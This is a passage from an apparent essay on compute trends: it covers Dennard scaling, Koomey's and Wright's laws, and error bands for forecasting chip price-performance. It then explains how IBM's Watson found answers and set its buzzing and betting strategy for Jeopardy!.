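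Chip makers never followed the recipe exactly. According to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005), they kept the supply voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. They could do this because they had switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws much less power. After that, voltages fell as transistors shrank, but designers raised clock speeds (the number of steps a processor takes each second) faster than transistor speeds improved. Power per unit of area rose about 30-fold from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, so heat was already becoming a problem before the voltage stopped falling.

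### Leakage and the floor on voltage

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold a little current still leaks through, and the amount depends exponentially on the threshold voltage V_t:

leakage ∝ e^(−V_t / V_0)

In the formula for standby power in Taur (2002), leakage grows exponentially as a transistor's threshold voltage falls, at a rate set by a voltage V_0. V_0 depends mainly on temperature and doesn't shrink with the transistor. Horowitz and colleagues' figures imply a V_0 of about 35 millivolts, so lowering the threshold by 80 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten. Dennard and colleagues had lowered the threshold from about 2 volts to 0.4, and most circuits could tolerate the resulting leakage. Going from 0.4 volts to 0.2 would multiply the leakage about 300-fold in each of a chip's millions of transistors.

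Dennard and colleagues warned in 1974 that leakage wouldn't scale like everything else. They considered lowering the temperature to address this, but found that it would disrupt the rest of their scaling scheme.

Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold voltage makes a transistor switch more slowly, because the current through it depends on how far the gate voltage exceeds the threshold. From the 130-nanometer generation of chips in the early 2000s, the supply voltage therefore fell slowly or not at all. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) puts the practical minimum at about 1 volt and notes that the insulating layer under the gate had also become only a few atoms thick. Clock speeds stopped rising in 2007.

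If a transistor's dimensions shrink by a factor of k and its voltage stays the same, the energy it uses per switch falls only by a factor of k, because energy is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared and only the capacitance falls. With k = 2, four times as many transistors fit in a given area, and each uses half as much energy per switch. Power per unit of area therefore doubles even if the clock speed stays the same. Manufacturers kept putting more transistors on chips, but they could no longer run all of them at ever higher speeds.

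### More cores, specialized circuits and shorter numbers

Designers responded by putting several cores on each chip. Horowitz and colleagues explain that two cores at half speed can do as much work as one at full speed, with less energy per operation, because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage.

Specialized circuits save energy by leaving out the overhead of a general-purpose processor. Nvidia added one such circuit, the tensor core, to its GPUs in 2017. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, a first-generation tensor core could do 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle, enough to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of numbers and add a third, while an ordinary GPU core does one of each. Chip designers also moved to shorter number formats.

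Under Dennard scaling, nearly every program ran faster on each new generation of chips without any changes to its code. The newer methods only help programs that suit them. Neural networks suit them very well because their arithmetic is easy to do in parallel and doesn't need high-precision numbers. This helps explain why arithmetic on AI chips kept getting cheaper fairly quickly while progress in ordinary processors slowed greatly.

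It also weakens the case for premise 2, that the cost of computing will keep falling at a similar rate. The historical trend owes much to a mechanism that no longer works, so it is a poor guide to how long current methods will last. Some of the recent gains in speed have come from using more electricity. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison, Nvidia's B300 GPU draws two to three times as much power as the top server processors of 2025.

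### Why energy matters more than price in a phone

The speed of any computer is the product of two numbers:

operations per second = operations per joule × watts

The owner of a desktop computer can get more speed by buying more chips and plugging them in. A phone's battery and lack of a fan limit it to a few watts (joules per second), so it can become much faster only by doing more with each joule, and cheaper chips don't help with that. ENIAC used about 30 joules for each addition. At that efficiency, a phone would need two and a half seconds per addition, even at the 12 watts that the iPhone 16 Pro's chip draws at its peak. That chip actually uses about 5 trillionths of a joule per operation.

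*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the fall in energy use per operation, from about 100 joules in the 1940s to millionths of a joule in early personal computers and billionths in the Pentium III. This trend is called Koomey's law. In their 2009 paper, Koomey and colleagues found that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour at full load had doubled every 1.57 years since 1946. Smaller transistors reduced both cost and energy use, so computers could become cheaper and more portable at the same time.

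Designers can use such gains to make a device faster or reduce its power use. They mostly chose speed for personal computers. Performance doubled every 1.45 years and efficiency every 1.49 years, so power use at full load hardly changed. Mobile devices needed some of the gain for battery life. According to Scientific American's *Looking forward energy efficiency from the computer to the cloud*, a MacBook Air that ran for seven hours on its battery would have lasted 2.5 seconds at the efficiency of a much older computer. That is a factor of about 10,000, or about 21 years of progress at the rate of Koomey's law.

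Efficiency had already been improving more slowly for years when the 2009 paper came out, but Koomey and his coauthors expected the long-term trend to continue for at least another five to ten years. Koomey later went back to the same data and found that efficiency had doubled every 2.6 years after 2000, as he explains in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (Koomey). He hadn't looked at those years separately before, and the six-decade average had hidden the slowdown.

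*Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month* (Koomey, 2017) attributes the slowdown to the end of voltage reductions. This fits the theory fairly well. If manufacturers halve the area of a transistor every two years, the number of switchings per joule doubles every 1.3 years under ideal Dennard scaling, but only every four years if the voltage stays constant. The actual doubling time of 2.6 years lies in between, perhaps because voltages still fell slightly and designers found other savings.

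Efficiency that doubles every year and a half grows 100-fold in a decade, but at the slower rate of one doubling every two and a half years it grows only 16-fold, as Koomey and AMD's Sam Naffziger pointed out in Electronic Design in 2016. They were more hopeful about ordinary use, since most computers run at full speed only 1–2% of the time and designers can save a lot of energy by switching off idle parts. Measured for ordinary use, the efficiency of AMD's notebook chips doubled every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. These savings do little for a chip that is busy running a large AI model.

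The efficiency of large machines has improved at rates similar to those Koomey found for the years after 2000. In *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, Koomey found that the efficiency of supercomputers doubled every 2.1 years from 2009 to 2019. In *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024) found a doubling time of 2.29 years for 2008 to 2023.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for the energy efficiency of AI chips. Epoch AI's 2026 overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29% a year. An example in the same overview is closer to the lower rate. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computing per watt as the A100, from 2020, or 32% more each year.

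### A phone and a data-center chip

How much computing does a phone's power budget allow? Assume that a phone can give its processor 5 watts for more than a short burst. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, can do up to 1.4 trillion operations a second per watt on 16-bit numbers, by Epoch AI's figures. At that efficiency, the phone could do:

5 × 1.4 trillion = 7 trillion FLOP/s

A data-center chip now draws around 1,000 watts, 200 times as much as the phone. At the phone's efficiency, it could therefore do 200 times as much computation, or 1,400 trillion FLOP/s.

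Real phones are further behind. At the efficiency of the iPhone 16 Pro's chip, 5 watts would allow only about 1 trillion operations a second, roughly 1/1,500 of the data-center chip's speed. Some of this gap may come from comparing different number formats, and all these speeds are theoretical peaks.

A 5-watt phone would have to be 200 times as efficient as the H100 to do 1,400 trillion FLOP/s. That would take 7.6 doublings, or about 12 years at the original rate of Koomey's law or 20 years at the rate since 2000. AI models may reach phones sooner, because developers can also make the models smaller.

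### Bell's law, and the machines that didn't shrink

Moore's law is about the components on a chip, while Bell's law, named after the computer designer Gordon Bell, is about the kinds of computers people build with them. In 1972, Bell, Chen and Rege argued in *Effect of Technology on Near Term Computer Structures* that improvements in components largely determine which computers are possible. Bell (2007), in *Bell’s Law for the birth and death of computer classes*, defined a class as a set of computers in a particular price range with similar programming environments. Bell's law is the observation that a new class forms about once a decade and establishes a new industry. Minicomputers, personal computers and smartphones are examples of such classes.

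Moore's law helps explain why new classes of computer keep appearing. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in a decade. If a chip of a given size still costs about the same to make, a manufacturer can sell a much more powerful computer at the old price, or a computer similar to the old one for far less. The cheaper computer may attract new buyers. But Moore's law alone isn't enough to predict which products will succeed, since that also depends on software, networks and what people want to do with a computer.

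The abstract of Bell's paper describes both of these paths and a third, a race to build the largest machine possible. The popular picture of computers shrinking from rooms to pockets omits the third. A given amount of computing now fits in far less space, but the most powerful computers are bigger than ever. People could walk inside a computer in the early 1950s, and the 2008 version of *Bell's Law* predicted that by 2010 a single cluster with millions of processors would be the size of a building.

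The largest AI data centers can draw far more power than ENIAC did. In November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had enough power for about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects about 80% of such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The New Carlisle figure is about 7,000 times ENIAC's consumption and more than the roughly 800 megawatts that San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 in Memphis has slightly less power, at 946 megawatts, but more computing capacity, equal to 1.5 million H100s by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Colossus 2's power would run about 190 million phones at 5 watts each.

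A phone can get faster only by becoming more efficient, but a data center can also use more power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every 7 months and the record for power every 10 months. That is growth of about 230% and 130% a year, so computing per watt grew about 43% a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 40% for individual chips. Measured in doublings, about 70% of the growth in the largest sites' computing capacity came from using more electricity and the rest from using it more efficiently.

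## Whether the fall in cost can be projected forward

Premise 2 is that computing will keep getting cheaper at a similar rate. One reason to doubt it is that the mechanism behind much of the past fall in cost no longer works, though engineers have found substitutes before. We can also judge the premise by how well simple trend lines have predicted the costs of many different technologies.

### Two rules for falling costs

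Researchers have mostly compared two rules. One is a generalized version of Moore's law, in which the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage every year:

C(t) = C₀ e^(−at)

C₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and a is the rate of decline. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, put a at about 0.50 for transistors, which means the price of a transistor fell about 39% a year.

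Theodore Wright proposed the other rule in 1936 after studying the cost of airplanes. In Wright's law, cost depends on x, the number of units that manufacturers have made so far:

C(x) = B x^(−w)

Under Wright's law, the cost of making one unit of a product is Bx^(−w), where x is the total number made so far and B and w are constants. Every doubling of x therefore multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). For transistors w is about 0.85, so each doubling cut the price by about 44%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing, but a growing market also gives them a reason to spend more on research.

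If the generalized Moore's law is right, costs fall whatever anyone does. If Wright's law is right, they fall only as long as people keep buying. The two are hard to tell apart because production itself tends to grow exponentially. Suppose that x = x₀ e^(rt). Putting this into Wright's law gives:

C = B x₀^(−w) e^(−wrt)

This is the generalized Moore's law with a = wr. For transistors, w was 0.85 and r was about 0.58 (growth of 79% a year), so a would be 0.49, almost exactly the measured rate of decline. Nobody could tell from this record alone whether time or production brought the price down.

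Booms and slumps in production would help separate the effect of production experience from that of other progress, but cumulative production smooths them out. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the growth of DRAM production varied about twice as much from year to year as the growth of cumulative production. Wars provide a better test, because governments order weapons in quantities that have little to do with their price. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) used data from the Second World War and found that production experience and progress unrelated to it contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

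The distinction could matter a lot for AI chips, because their production has grown so quickly. According to Epoch AI, quarterly spending on them rose from about $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025. At that pace, it would exceed the output of the world economy within seven years. The computing power purchased nearly quadrupled every year (r = 1.34). If Wright's law fully explained the 49% annual growth in performance per dollar, w would be about 0.30. If production then slowed to doubling each year, performance per dollar would grow only 23% a year. Three years of data are far too few to estimate w, and AI chips also benefit from experience with other chips, so this calculation shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

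### Testing the rules on past data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two rules and four others on 62 technologies, from beer to DRAM, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each rule to the data available by some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened later. Wright's law did best, but the generalized Moore's law came close. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

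The tests also favored Wright's law by using the actual production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. The square root of the error, measured in logarithms, typically rose by about 0.025 a year. For example, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to project that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error grows from a factor of two in 2020 to a factor of about five in 2030.

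Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed a way to calculate such ranges. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with a trend:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + s_t

Here μ is the average yearly change and s_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate. If a shortage makes a technology more expensive one year, the forecast for later years starts from the new, higher price instead of returning to the old trend line. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on N years of past changes, the variance of the error is approximately:

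K² × (τ + τ²/N)

The τ term inside the parentheses comes from future shocks, and the τ²/N term comes from misjudging the trend. The second term is larger when a long forecast is based on a short record.

Farmer and Lafond checked this on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the five previous yearly changes. The errors grew with τ as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implies, because each year's change tended to resemble the previous year's. Once they allowed for this correlation, the formula matched the errors well.

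This is fairly strong evidence that trends in technology costs are useful for forecasting, though the sample is somewhat favorable. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that hadn't clearly become cheaper, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past wouldn't have known which ones to drop. Even among the remaining 53, progress over the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable, so the price of computing is likely to be harder to forecast than most.

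### A ten-year projection with an error band

If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, in ten years it will be about 54 times what it is now (1.49^10). Farmer and Lafond's formula can give an error band for this figure.

Epoch AI's spending-weighted series covers only three years, but its comparison of Nvidia's P100 and GB300 covers nine and gives the same 49%, so N can be 9. The size of the yearly shocks has to come from another technology. For transistors, K was 0.24, which gives:

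0.24² × (10 + 100/9) = 1.22

Allowing for the correlation between shocks raises the variance to 2.14. The standard deviation is the square root, 1.46, and e^1.46 is about 4.3. So there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true figure will be within a factor of 4.3 of the projection, or between 12 and 230. That range corresponds to annual growth of 29% to 72%.

The table shows how the band changes with other assumptions. Each range gives the multiple of today's performance per dollar after ten years.

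| Years of data (N) | Size of yearly shocks (K) | Two-in-three range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.24 (transistors) | 12 to 230 | 5 to 600 |
| 9 | 0.38 (DRAM) | 5 to 550 | 1.2 to 2,400 |
| 3 | 0.24 (transistors) | 7 to 390 | 2 to 1,400 |

Epoch AI's own 90% interval for the growth rate, 36% to 66%, would give a much narrower range of 22 to 160 if compounded for ten years. But that interval covers only uncertainty about the trend from 2023 to 2025, not future shocks.

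The history of computing suggests that the wider bands are not too pessimistic. Nordhaus's long-run average implies that computing per dollar grows about 80-fold in a decade. That figure was about 9 times too high for 1975 to 1985 and 21 times too low for 1985 to 1995.

The evidence that improvement will continue is thus much better than the evidence that it will continue at a similar rate. Even the low end of the 90% range in the first row is a fivefold gain.

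### Why the trend might bend

The error band treats a slowdown and an acceleration as equally likely. There are a few reasons to think a slowdown is more likely. One is that progress in chips has required more and more research.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, added up the relevant research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment. They divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. The estimated number of researchers grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Other ways of counting the industry's research gave increases between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting only Intel's research gave a 347-fold increase, but that is misleading because Intel was tiny in 1971.

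A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected that it's no surprise a doubling now takes about 25 times as many researchers. After 25 doublings, the next one adds tens of millions of times as much density as the first did. This is a fair point about whether ideas have become harder to find, but it makes little difference to a forecast, because premise 2 is about percentage growth. To keep that growth steady, the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years.

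Chip makers could afford this because their market was growing. Semiconductor manufacturing rose from 0.09% of US GDP in 1965 to 0.77% in 1997, according to the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). An industry's share of the economy can't grow forever, but AI spending may keep the chip industry's share growing for some time.

Factories have become more expensive too. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years, or rises almost sixfold in a decade. This doesn't necessarily make chips more expensive, because if a factory's output of transistors grows 32-fold over the same decade, its building cost per transistor falls by more than 80%. But the owner has to sell all those transistors, so each new generation of factories needs a larger market than the last.

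Physics also sets a limit on how little energy an operation can use. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated this limit for the current type of chip. Most of the energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them, so the energy per operation is approximately:

E = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

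Ho and colleagues chose a plausible range for the best achievable value of each quantity, such as 0.1 to 0.6 volts for the voltage and 30 to 3,000 for the number of switches. They then drew random combinations of values from these ranges. Their central estimate is that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100. One standard deviation in either direction spans about 40 to 1,000 times.

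If efficiency grows 40% a year, it will reach 40 times the H100's level around 2033 and 200 times around 2038. A ten-year projection would therefore probably stay below the limit.

A limit on energy efficiency would eventually limit how far the total cost of computing can fall, because that cost includes electricity. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the cost of running it for five years at about $3,000. If hardware with the same performance became 54 times cheaper but no more efficient, it would cost about $560 plus the same $3,000 for electricity, so the total would fall only about ninefold. If efficiency also grew 40% a year for ten years, the electricity would cost about $100 and the total would fall 50-fold.

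### What could keep costs falling

*The real cost of sequencing* describes the long trend of progress in computing as a series of overlapping S-curves, in which each innovation improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off as another takes over. This describes the past well, but it doesn't guarantee that the next innovation will arrive before the current one levels off. Improvement in ordinary processors did slow after Dennard scaling ended.

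More specialized chips might bring further gains. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of them serve this kind of arithmetic, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs only about 4,800, so designers may have roughly a tenfold overhead to reduce. However, the estimated 200-fold gain already includes this reduction, and a chip with less overhead can do fewer kinds of work.

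Number formats with fewer bits save energy because a multiplier's complexity grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 could cut the energy per multiplication by a factor of up to 16, but as with speed, much of this gain is already in use.

Manufacturers can also combine several pieces of silicon in one GPU. Nvidia's GPUs had grown almost as large as the printing equipment allows, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the company responded by building its Blackwell GPUs from more than one piece. Smaller pieces are less likely to contain defects, which saves some money, but a GPU with twice as much silicon still costs more to make.

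Stacking chips could do more for efficiency, because moving data takes so much energy. By Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM takes about 80 trillionths of a joule, around 500 times as much as a 16-bit operation. High-bandwidth memory is already made of stacked chips. Stacking processors is harder because heat doesn't easily escape from the middle layers.

New kinds of hardware might avoid the limit. Ho and colleagues' estimate doesn't apply to optical or analog computers, or to reversible circuits, which recover some of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat.

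AI could also speed up hardware research. If AI systems did some of the work, research effort could keep growing without ever more human researchers, which would address the problem that Bloom and colleagues found. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, doubted that AI would accelerate hardware progress quickly, because energy efficiency is nearing the physical limits of semiconductors. That objection is weaker for price, since AI could make chips cheaper to design or manufacture without changing how a transistor works.

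Even skeptics such as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought hardware could improve by at most about 100-fold in 15 years, mostly through better chip design. That is at most 36% a year, or about 22-fold in ten years, which is less than half of the 54-fold projection but well within the error band.

### A law that the industry planned by

Moore's law has a reputation for accuracy partly because people revised it. Mollick (2006) argues in *Establishing Moore's Law* that it was a series of different laws, each suited to the industry of its time. People changed both the doubling time and the type of chip they applied it to. By the early 1980s they applied it mainly to DRAM, which was easier to pack with transistors than microprocessors.

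When Moore revised his forecast in 1975, he correctly predicted that doubling would slow to every two years, but he was wrong about when. He expected the number of components on a chip to keep doubling every year until about 1980, with the help of a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device. That memory failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown came almost immediately, so chips had fewer components than he had forecast.

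Moore's law also influenced the trend it predicted. Making a more advanced chip requires new equipment and materials from many companies, and none of them wants to invest years before the others are ready. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) reports that Intel depended on these suppliers, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and established national and international technology roadmaps. A shared schedule made it safer for each company to invest. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* points out that falling behind the schedule was dangerous because competitors were trying to keep up with it too.

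This partly explains how progress stayed so steady while research became less productive. Companies had a target and spent whatever it took to reach it, which included increasing research 18-fold. The steady trend therefore reflects the industry's willingness to pay as well as the technology.

A shared target can keep progress on schedule through technical setbacks that would otherwise cause delays. But the target lasts only as long as companies believe that they can reach it and that customers will pay for the result. If companies stop believing either, progress could slow more abruptly than forecasters would expect from a random walk fitted to the steady years.

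Also, the target was for transistors, not the price of computing. Bloom and colleagues found that transistor counts were still growing at about the usual rate in 2014, but the computing power a dollar buys in an ordinary processor had been growing much more slowly since 2005.

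## How Watson answered Jeopardy! clues

Even if computing keeps getting cheaper, the argument still depends on premise 3, that more computing per dollar yields more capable AI. IBM's Watson can help test this premise because *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), a paper by its developers, describes in detail how the system found its answers.

### The game and how to measure play

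Three contestants face a board of 30 clues in six categories. One of them picks a clue and the host reads it aloud. Then a light comes on and the contestants may press their buzzers, though anyone who presses early must wait half a second before trying again. The first to buzz answers. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and lets the other two try.

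Three clues in each game are Daily Doubles. Only the player who picks one may answer it, and they must bet before seeing the clue. The game ends with Final Jeopardy, a single clue for all three players. They see its category, write their bets, and then have 30 seconds to answer. IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues that rely on pictures or sound, and categories that the host has to explain.

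Because wrong answers cost money, a player has to judge how likely an answer is to be right before buzzing. IBM's team therefore tracked both percent answered, the share of clues a system chooses to answer, and precision, the share of those it gets right.

Suppose a system would get 40 out of 100 clues right if it had to answer them all. If its confidence estimates perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, it could answer only the 50 clues it was most confident about and still get all 40 right, for a precision of 80%. If the estimates were meaningless, it would get about 20 of the 50 right, for a precision of 40%. So better confidence estimates could double the system's precision without any improvement in its answers.

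Ferrucci and his coauthors analyzed nearly 2,000 past games and found that winners typically answered 40–50% of the clues and got 85–95% of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62% and got 92% of those right.

These figures understate how many answers the winners knew, because a player who loses the race to the buzzer usually doesn't get to answer. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) uses simulations to estimate that average contestants try to buzz on 61% of clues, the 100 best players on 80% and the ten best on 85.5%. IBM tested Watson's accuracy without competition for the buzzer, so these estimates are a fairer comparison for its results than the winners' record.

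### IBM's starting point

IBM already had a question-answering system called PIQUANT, which a team of four had been developing for six years. It ranked among the top five or so in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations of such systems, where it got about a third of the questions right. After four weeks of adapting it to *Jeopardy!*, the researchers tried it on 500 randomly chosen clues. It answered 13% correctly when it attempted all of them, and 47% correctly when it attempted only the 5% where it was most confident.

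OpenEphyra, a system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, did no better. It had answered 45% of one set of TREC questions correctly with the help of live web search, but it got less than 15% of the *Jeopardy!* clues right. The IBM team acknowledged that more tuning would have improved both systems. Missing information can't have been PIQUANT's main problem, because the documents it searched contained the answers to more than 90% of the clues.

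The variety of the clues was a bigger obstacle. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the researchers found 2,500 different words for the type of answer wanted, such as "country" or "maneuver". The 200 most common covered less than half of the clues, so writing special rules for the common types wouldn't have been enough. Databases of facts weren't much help either. Even the finished version of Watson could recognize a relationship in the clue and look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2% of clues.

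The team spent months adding published algorithms to its old system, with little effect. In late 2007 it adopted a new design, DeepQA, which runs many methods side by side and learns from past clues how much weight to give each one. Watson used more than 100 such methods.

### From a clue to a list of candidates

To answer a clue such as "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", Watson relied on text its developers had collected in advance, because it couldn't use the internet during a game. The developers started with encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles, literary works and other sources. Software then found related web pages, broke them into short passages and kept the most informative ones. The collection came to about 200 million pages of text, according to IBM's white paper *Watson* (2011).

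The first stage during play is question analysis. Several programs parse the clue's grammar and look for names, dates and relationships. They also look for a word that indicates the type of answer and for the part of the clue that the answer would replace. In this clue, both are "He".

Some clues need more than one step. In one, contestants had to name the northernmost of the four countries that had no diplomatic relations with the US. Watson can first find the four countries as a separate question, which gives Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and then substitute them into the clue to find that North Korea is the farthest north.

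Next, Watson turns the clue into various search queries and runs them on several text search engines and databases. It extracts several hundred possible answers from the results, such as document titles or names in a passage.

Most of the candidate answers are wrong. Later stages can remove the wrong ones but can't add a right answer that the search missed, so the developers tuned the search mainly to avoid missing it. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues, which limited Watson's accuracy to roughly that level however good the later stages became.

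Examining every candidate closely would take too long, so Watson first applies quick tests, such as checking whether a candidate is likely to be the right type of thing. About 100 candidates pass this soft filter. The others skip the close examination but stay in the final ranking, where they could in principle still be chosen.

### Scoring the evidence

For each remaining candidate, Watson searches its text again, this time with the candidate added to the query. One passage it finds for the pardon clue reads "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

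More than 50 programs, called scorers, then rate how well the evidence supports each candidate. One counts the words that the clue and the passage share, giving more weight to rare words. Another measures the longest stretch of text that is similar in both. Neither can distinguish Nixon from Ford, since both names appear in the same passage. A third compares the grammatical structure of the clue and the passage. The clue describes the person who received the pardon, and in the passage that person is Nixon, so Nixon gets the higher score.

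Other scorers checked dates and places. One clue asked who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, and Watson's two best candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. The date scorer eliminated Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

Different scorers sometimes gave their highest scores to different answers. When a clue asked for the country that shares Chile's longest land border, Bolivia scored higher on simple search measures because the news had often covered its border dispute with Chile. Argentina scored higher on geography, on how well the passages supported it and on the reliability of the sources. Watson correctly ranked Argentina first.

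Before the final ranking, Watson merges candidates that mean the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combines their scores. It then uses the scores, which can number in the hundreds of thousands, to choose one answer and estimate the probability that it is right. To build this step, the developers ran the system on many clues with known answers and used machine learning to find which patterns of scores went with right answers. They trained separate models for different kinds of clues, since a score that helps with a factual clue may be useless for a wordplay puzzle.

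People designed the scorers, and the learning at this stage mostly determined how to combine them. A modern language model, by contrast, learns most of its abilities from text. No single algorithm dominated Watson's results, and an algorithm that helped early in the project could become less useful as the team added others that overlapped with it.

### Deciding when to buzz and how much to bet

Watson buzzes if its confidence in its best answer is above a threshold, which Tesauro and colleagues set near 50% for most of the game. If c is the probability that the answer is right and D is the clue's value, the expected change in Watson's score from answering is:

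c × D − (1 − c) × D = (2c − 1) × D

This is positive whenever c is above 0.5. Later simulations suggested that a lower threshold would have been better early in the game, partly because staying silent makes it easier for opponents to score. But Watson's confidence estimates were slightly too high around 50%, and its wrong answers at that level often revealed the right one, so the higher threshold may have been sensible.

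Near the end of a game, the best threshold can change drastically. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 before the last regular clue, worth $800, and its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800. A player with more than double everyone else's score can't lose in Final Jeopardy. A correct answer would secure the win, and a wrong one would still leave Watson with $27,200, more than double the second player's score, so answering wrongly would be no worse than staying silent. Watson's threshold therefore dropped to zero.

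For most Daily Doubles, Watson compared possible bets with the formula:

chance of winning = p × V(S + bet) + (1 − p) × V(S − bet)

Here p is the estimated chance of answering correctly, S is Watson's score, and V is its chance of winning the game from a given position. Tesauro and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate V from millions of simulated games. In one practice game, Watson had $11,000 and each opponent had $4,200. Watson had answered all four earlier clues in the category correctly, so p was 75%. The best bet under the formula was about $9,300. Watson bet $6,700 because the team had added limits on risk, which lowered its estimated chance of winning by only 0.2 percentage points.

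Good strategy contributed a lot to Watson's strength. In simulations, Watson won 50% of games with simple rules for betting, buzzing and choosing clues, and 70% with more advanced methods. The improvement did not require better answers, and the strategy programs ran on a single server with a few cores.

### How accuracy and speed improved

By September 2008, DeepQA could answer more than half of all clues correctly, compared with PIQUANT's 13%. By the end of that year, it had about 70% precision when answering 70% of clues, on 12,000 clues that the developers had kept out of its training. By the time of the 2010 paper, its precision when answering the same share of clues had risen to about 85%. Progress had slowed by then because the remaining problems were either very difficult or affected only a few clues. Ferrucci, who led the project, gave the example of a clue about a man who, on hearing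 that George Mallory's body had been discovered, said he still thought he was first. To answer "Edmund Hillary", Watson had to connect the two men through Mount Everest, which the clue doesn't mention.

The table compares these results with Tesauro and colleagues' estimates for human players. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| System or players | Percent answered | Precision | Right per 100 clues | Wrong per 100 clues |
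|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT | 100% | 13% | 13 | 87 |
| DeepQA, end of 2008 | 70% | 70% | 49 | 21 |
| DeepQA, 2010 paper | 70% | 85% | 60 | 10 |
| Average contestants | 61% | 87% | 53 | 8 |
| The 100 best players | 80% | 89% | 71 | 9 |
| The ten best players | 85.5% | 91.5% | 78 | 7 |

On this measure, the Watson of the 2010 paper was better than an average contestant but well behind the top players. The comparison is rough, because the human rates are estimates and Watson kept improving until the match. Watson's speed on the buzzer helped compensate. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two of the very best players all tried to buzz, Watson would be first about 70% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were equally fast.

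DeepQA was also useful beyond *Jeopardy!*. Without adaptation, the 2008 version got about 35% of TREC questions right. After a few weeks of work to add components designed for TREC and retrain the final ranking, it got more than 60%. PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, both built for such questions, scored under 50%.

Watson also had to be fast. At the end of 2008, it still took two hours to answer one clue on a single processor core, which ran at 2.6 GHz according to IBM (2010). Watson can analyze different candidate answers and passages independently, so the engineers could spread the work over many cores. They eventually reduced the time to about three seconds, which is 2,400 times faster. The final machine had 2,880 cores, each somewhat faster than the one in the two-hour figure, so parallel hardware can account for essentially all of the speedup.

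The developers also needed a lot of computing for their experiments. They ran more than 5,500 in three years, each averaging about 2,000 processor-hours. The total, about 11 million processor-hours, would keep about 420 processors busy around the clock for all three years. Ferrucci and his coauthors wrote that without this hardware they couldn't have run the experiments and probably wouldn't have thought of many of them.

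### The machine

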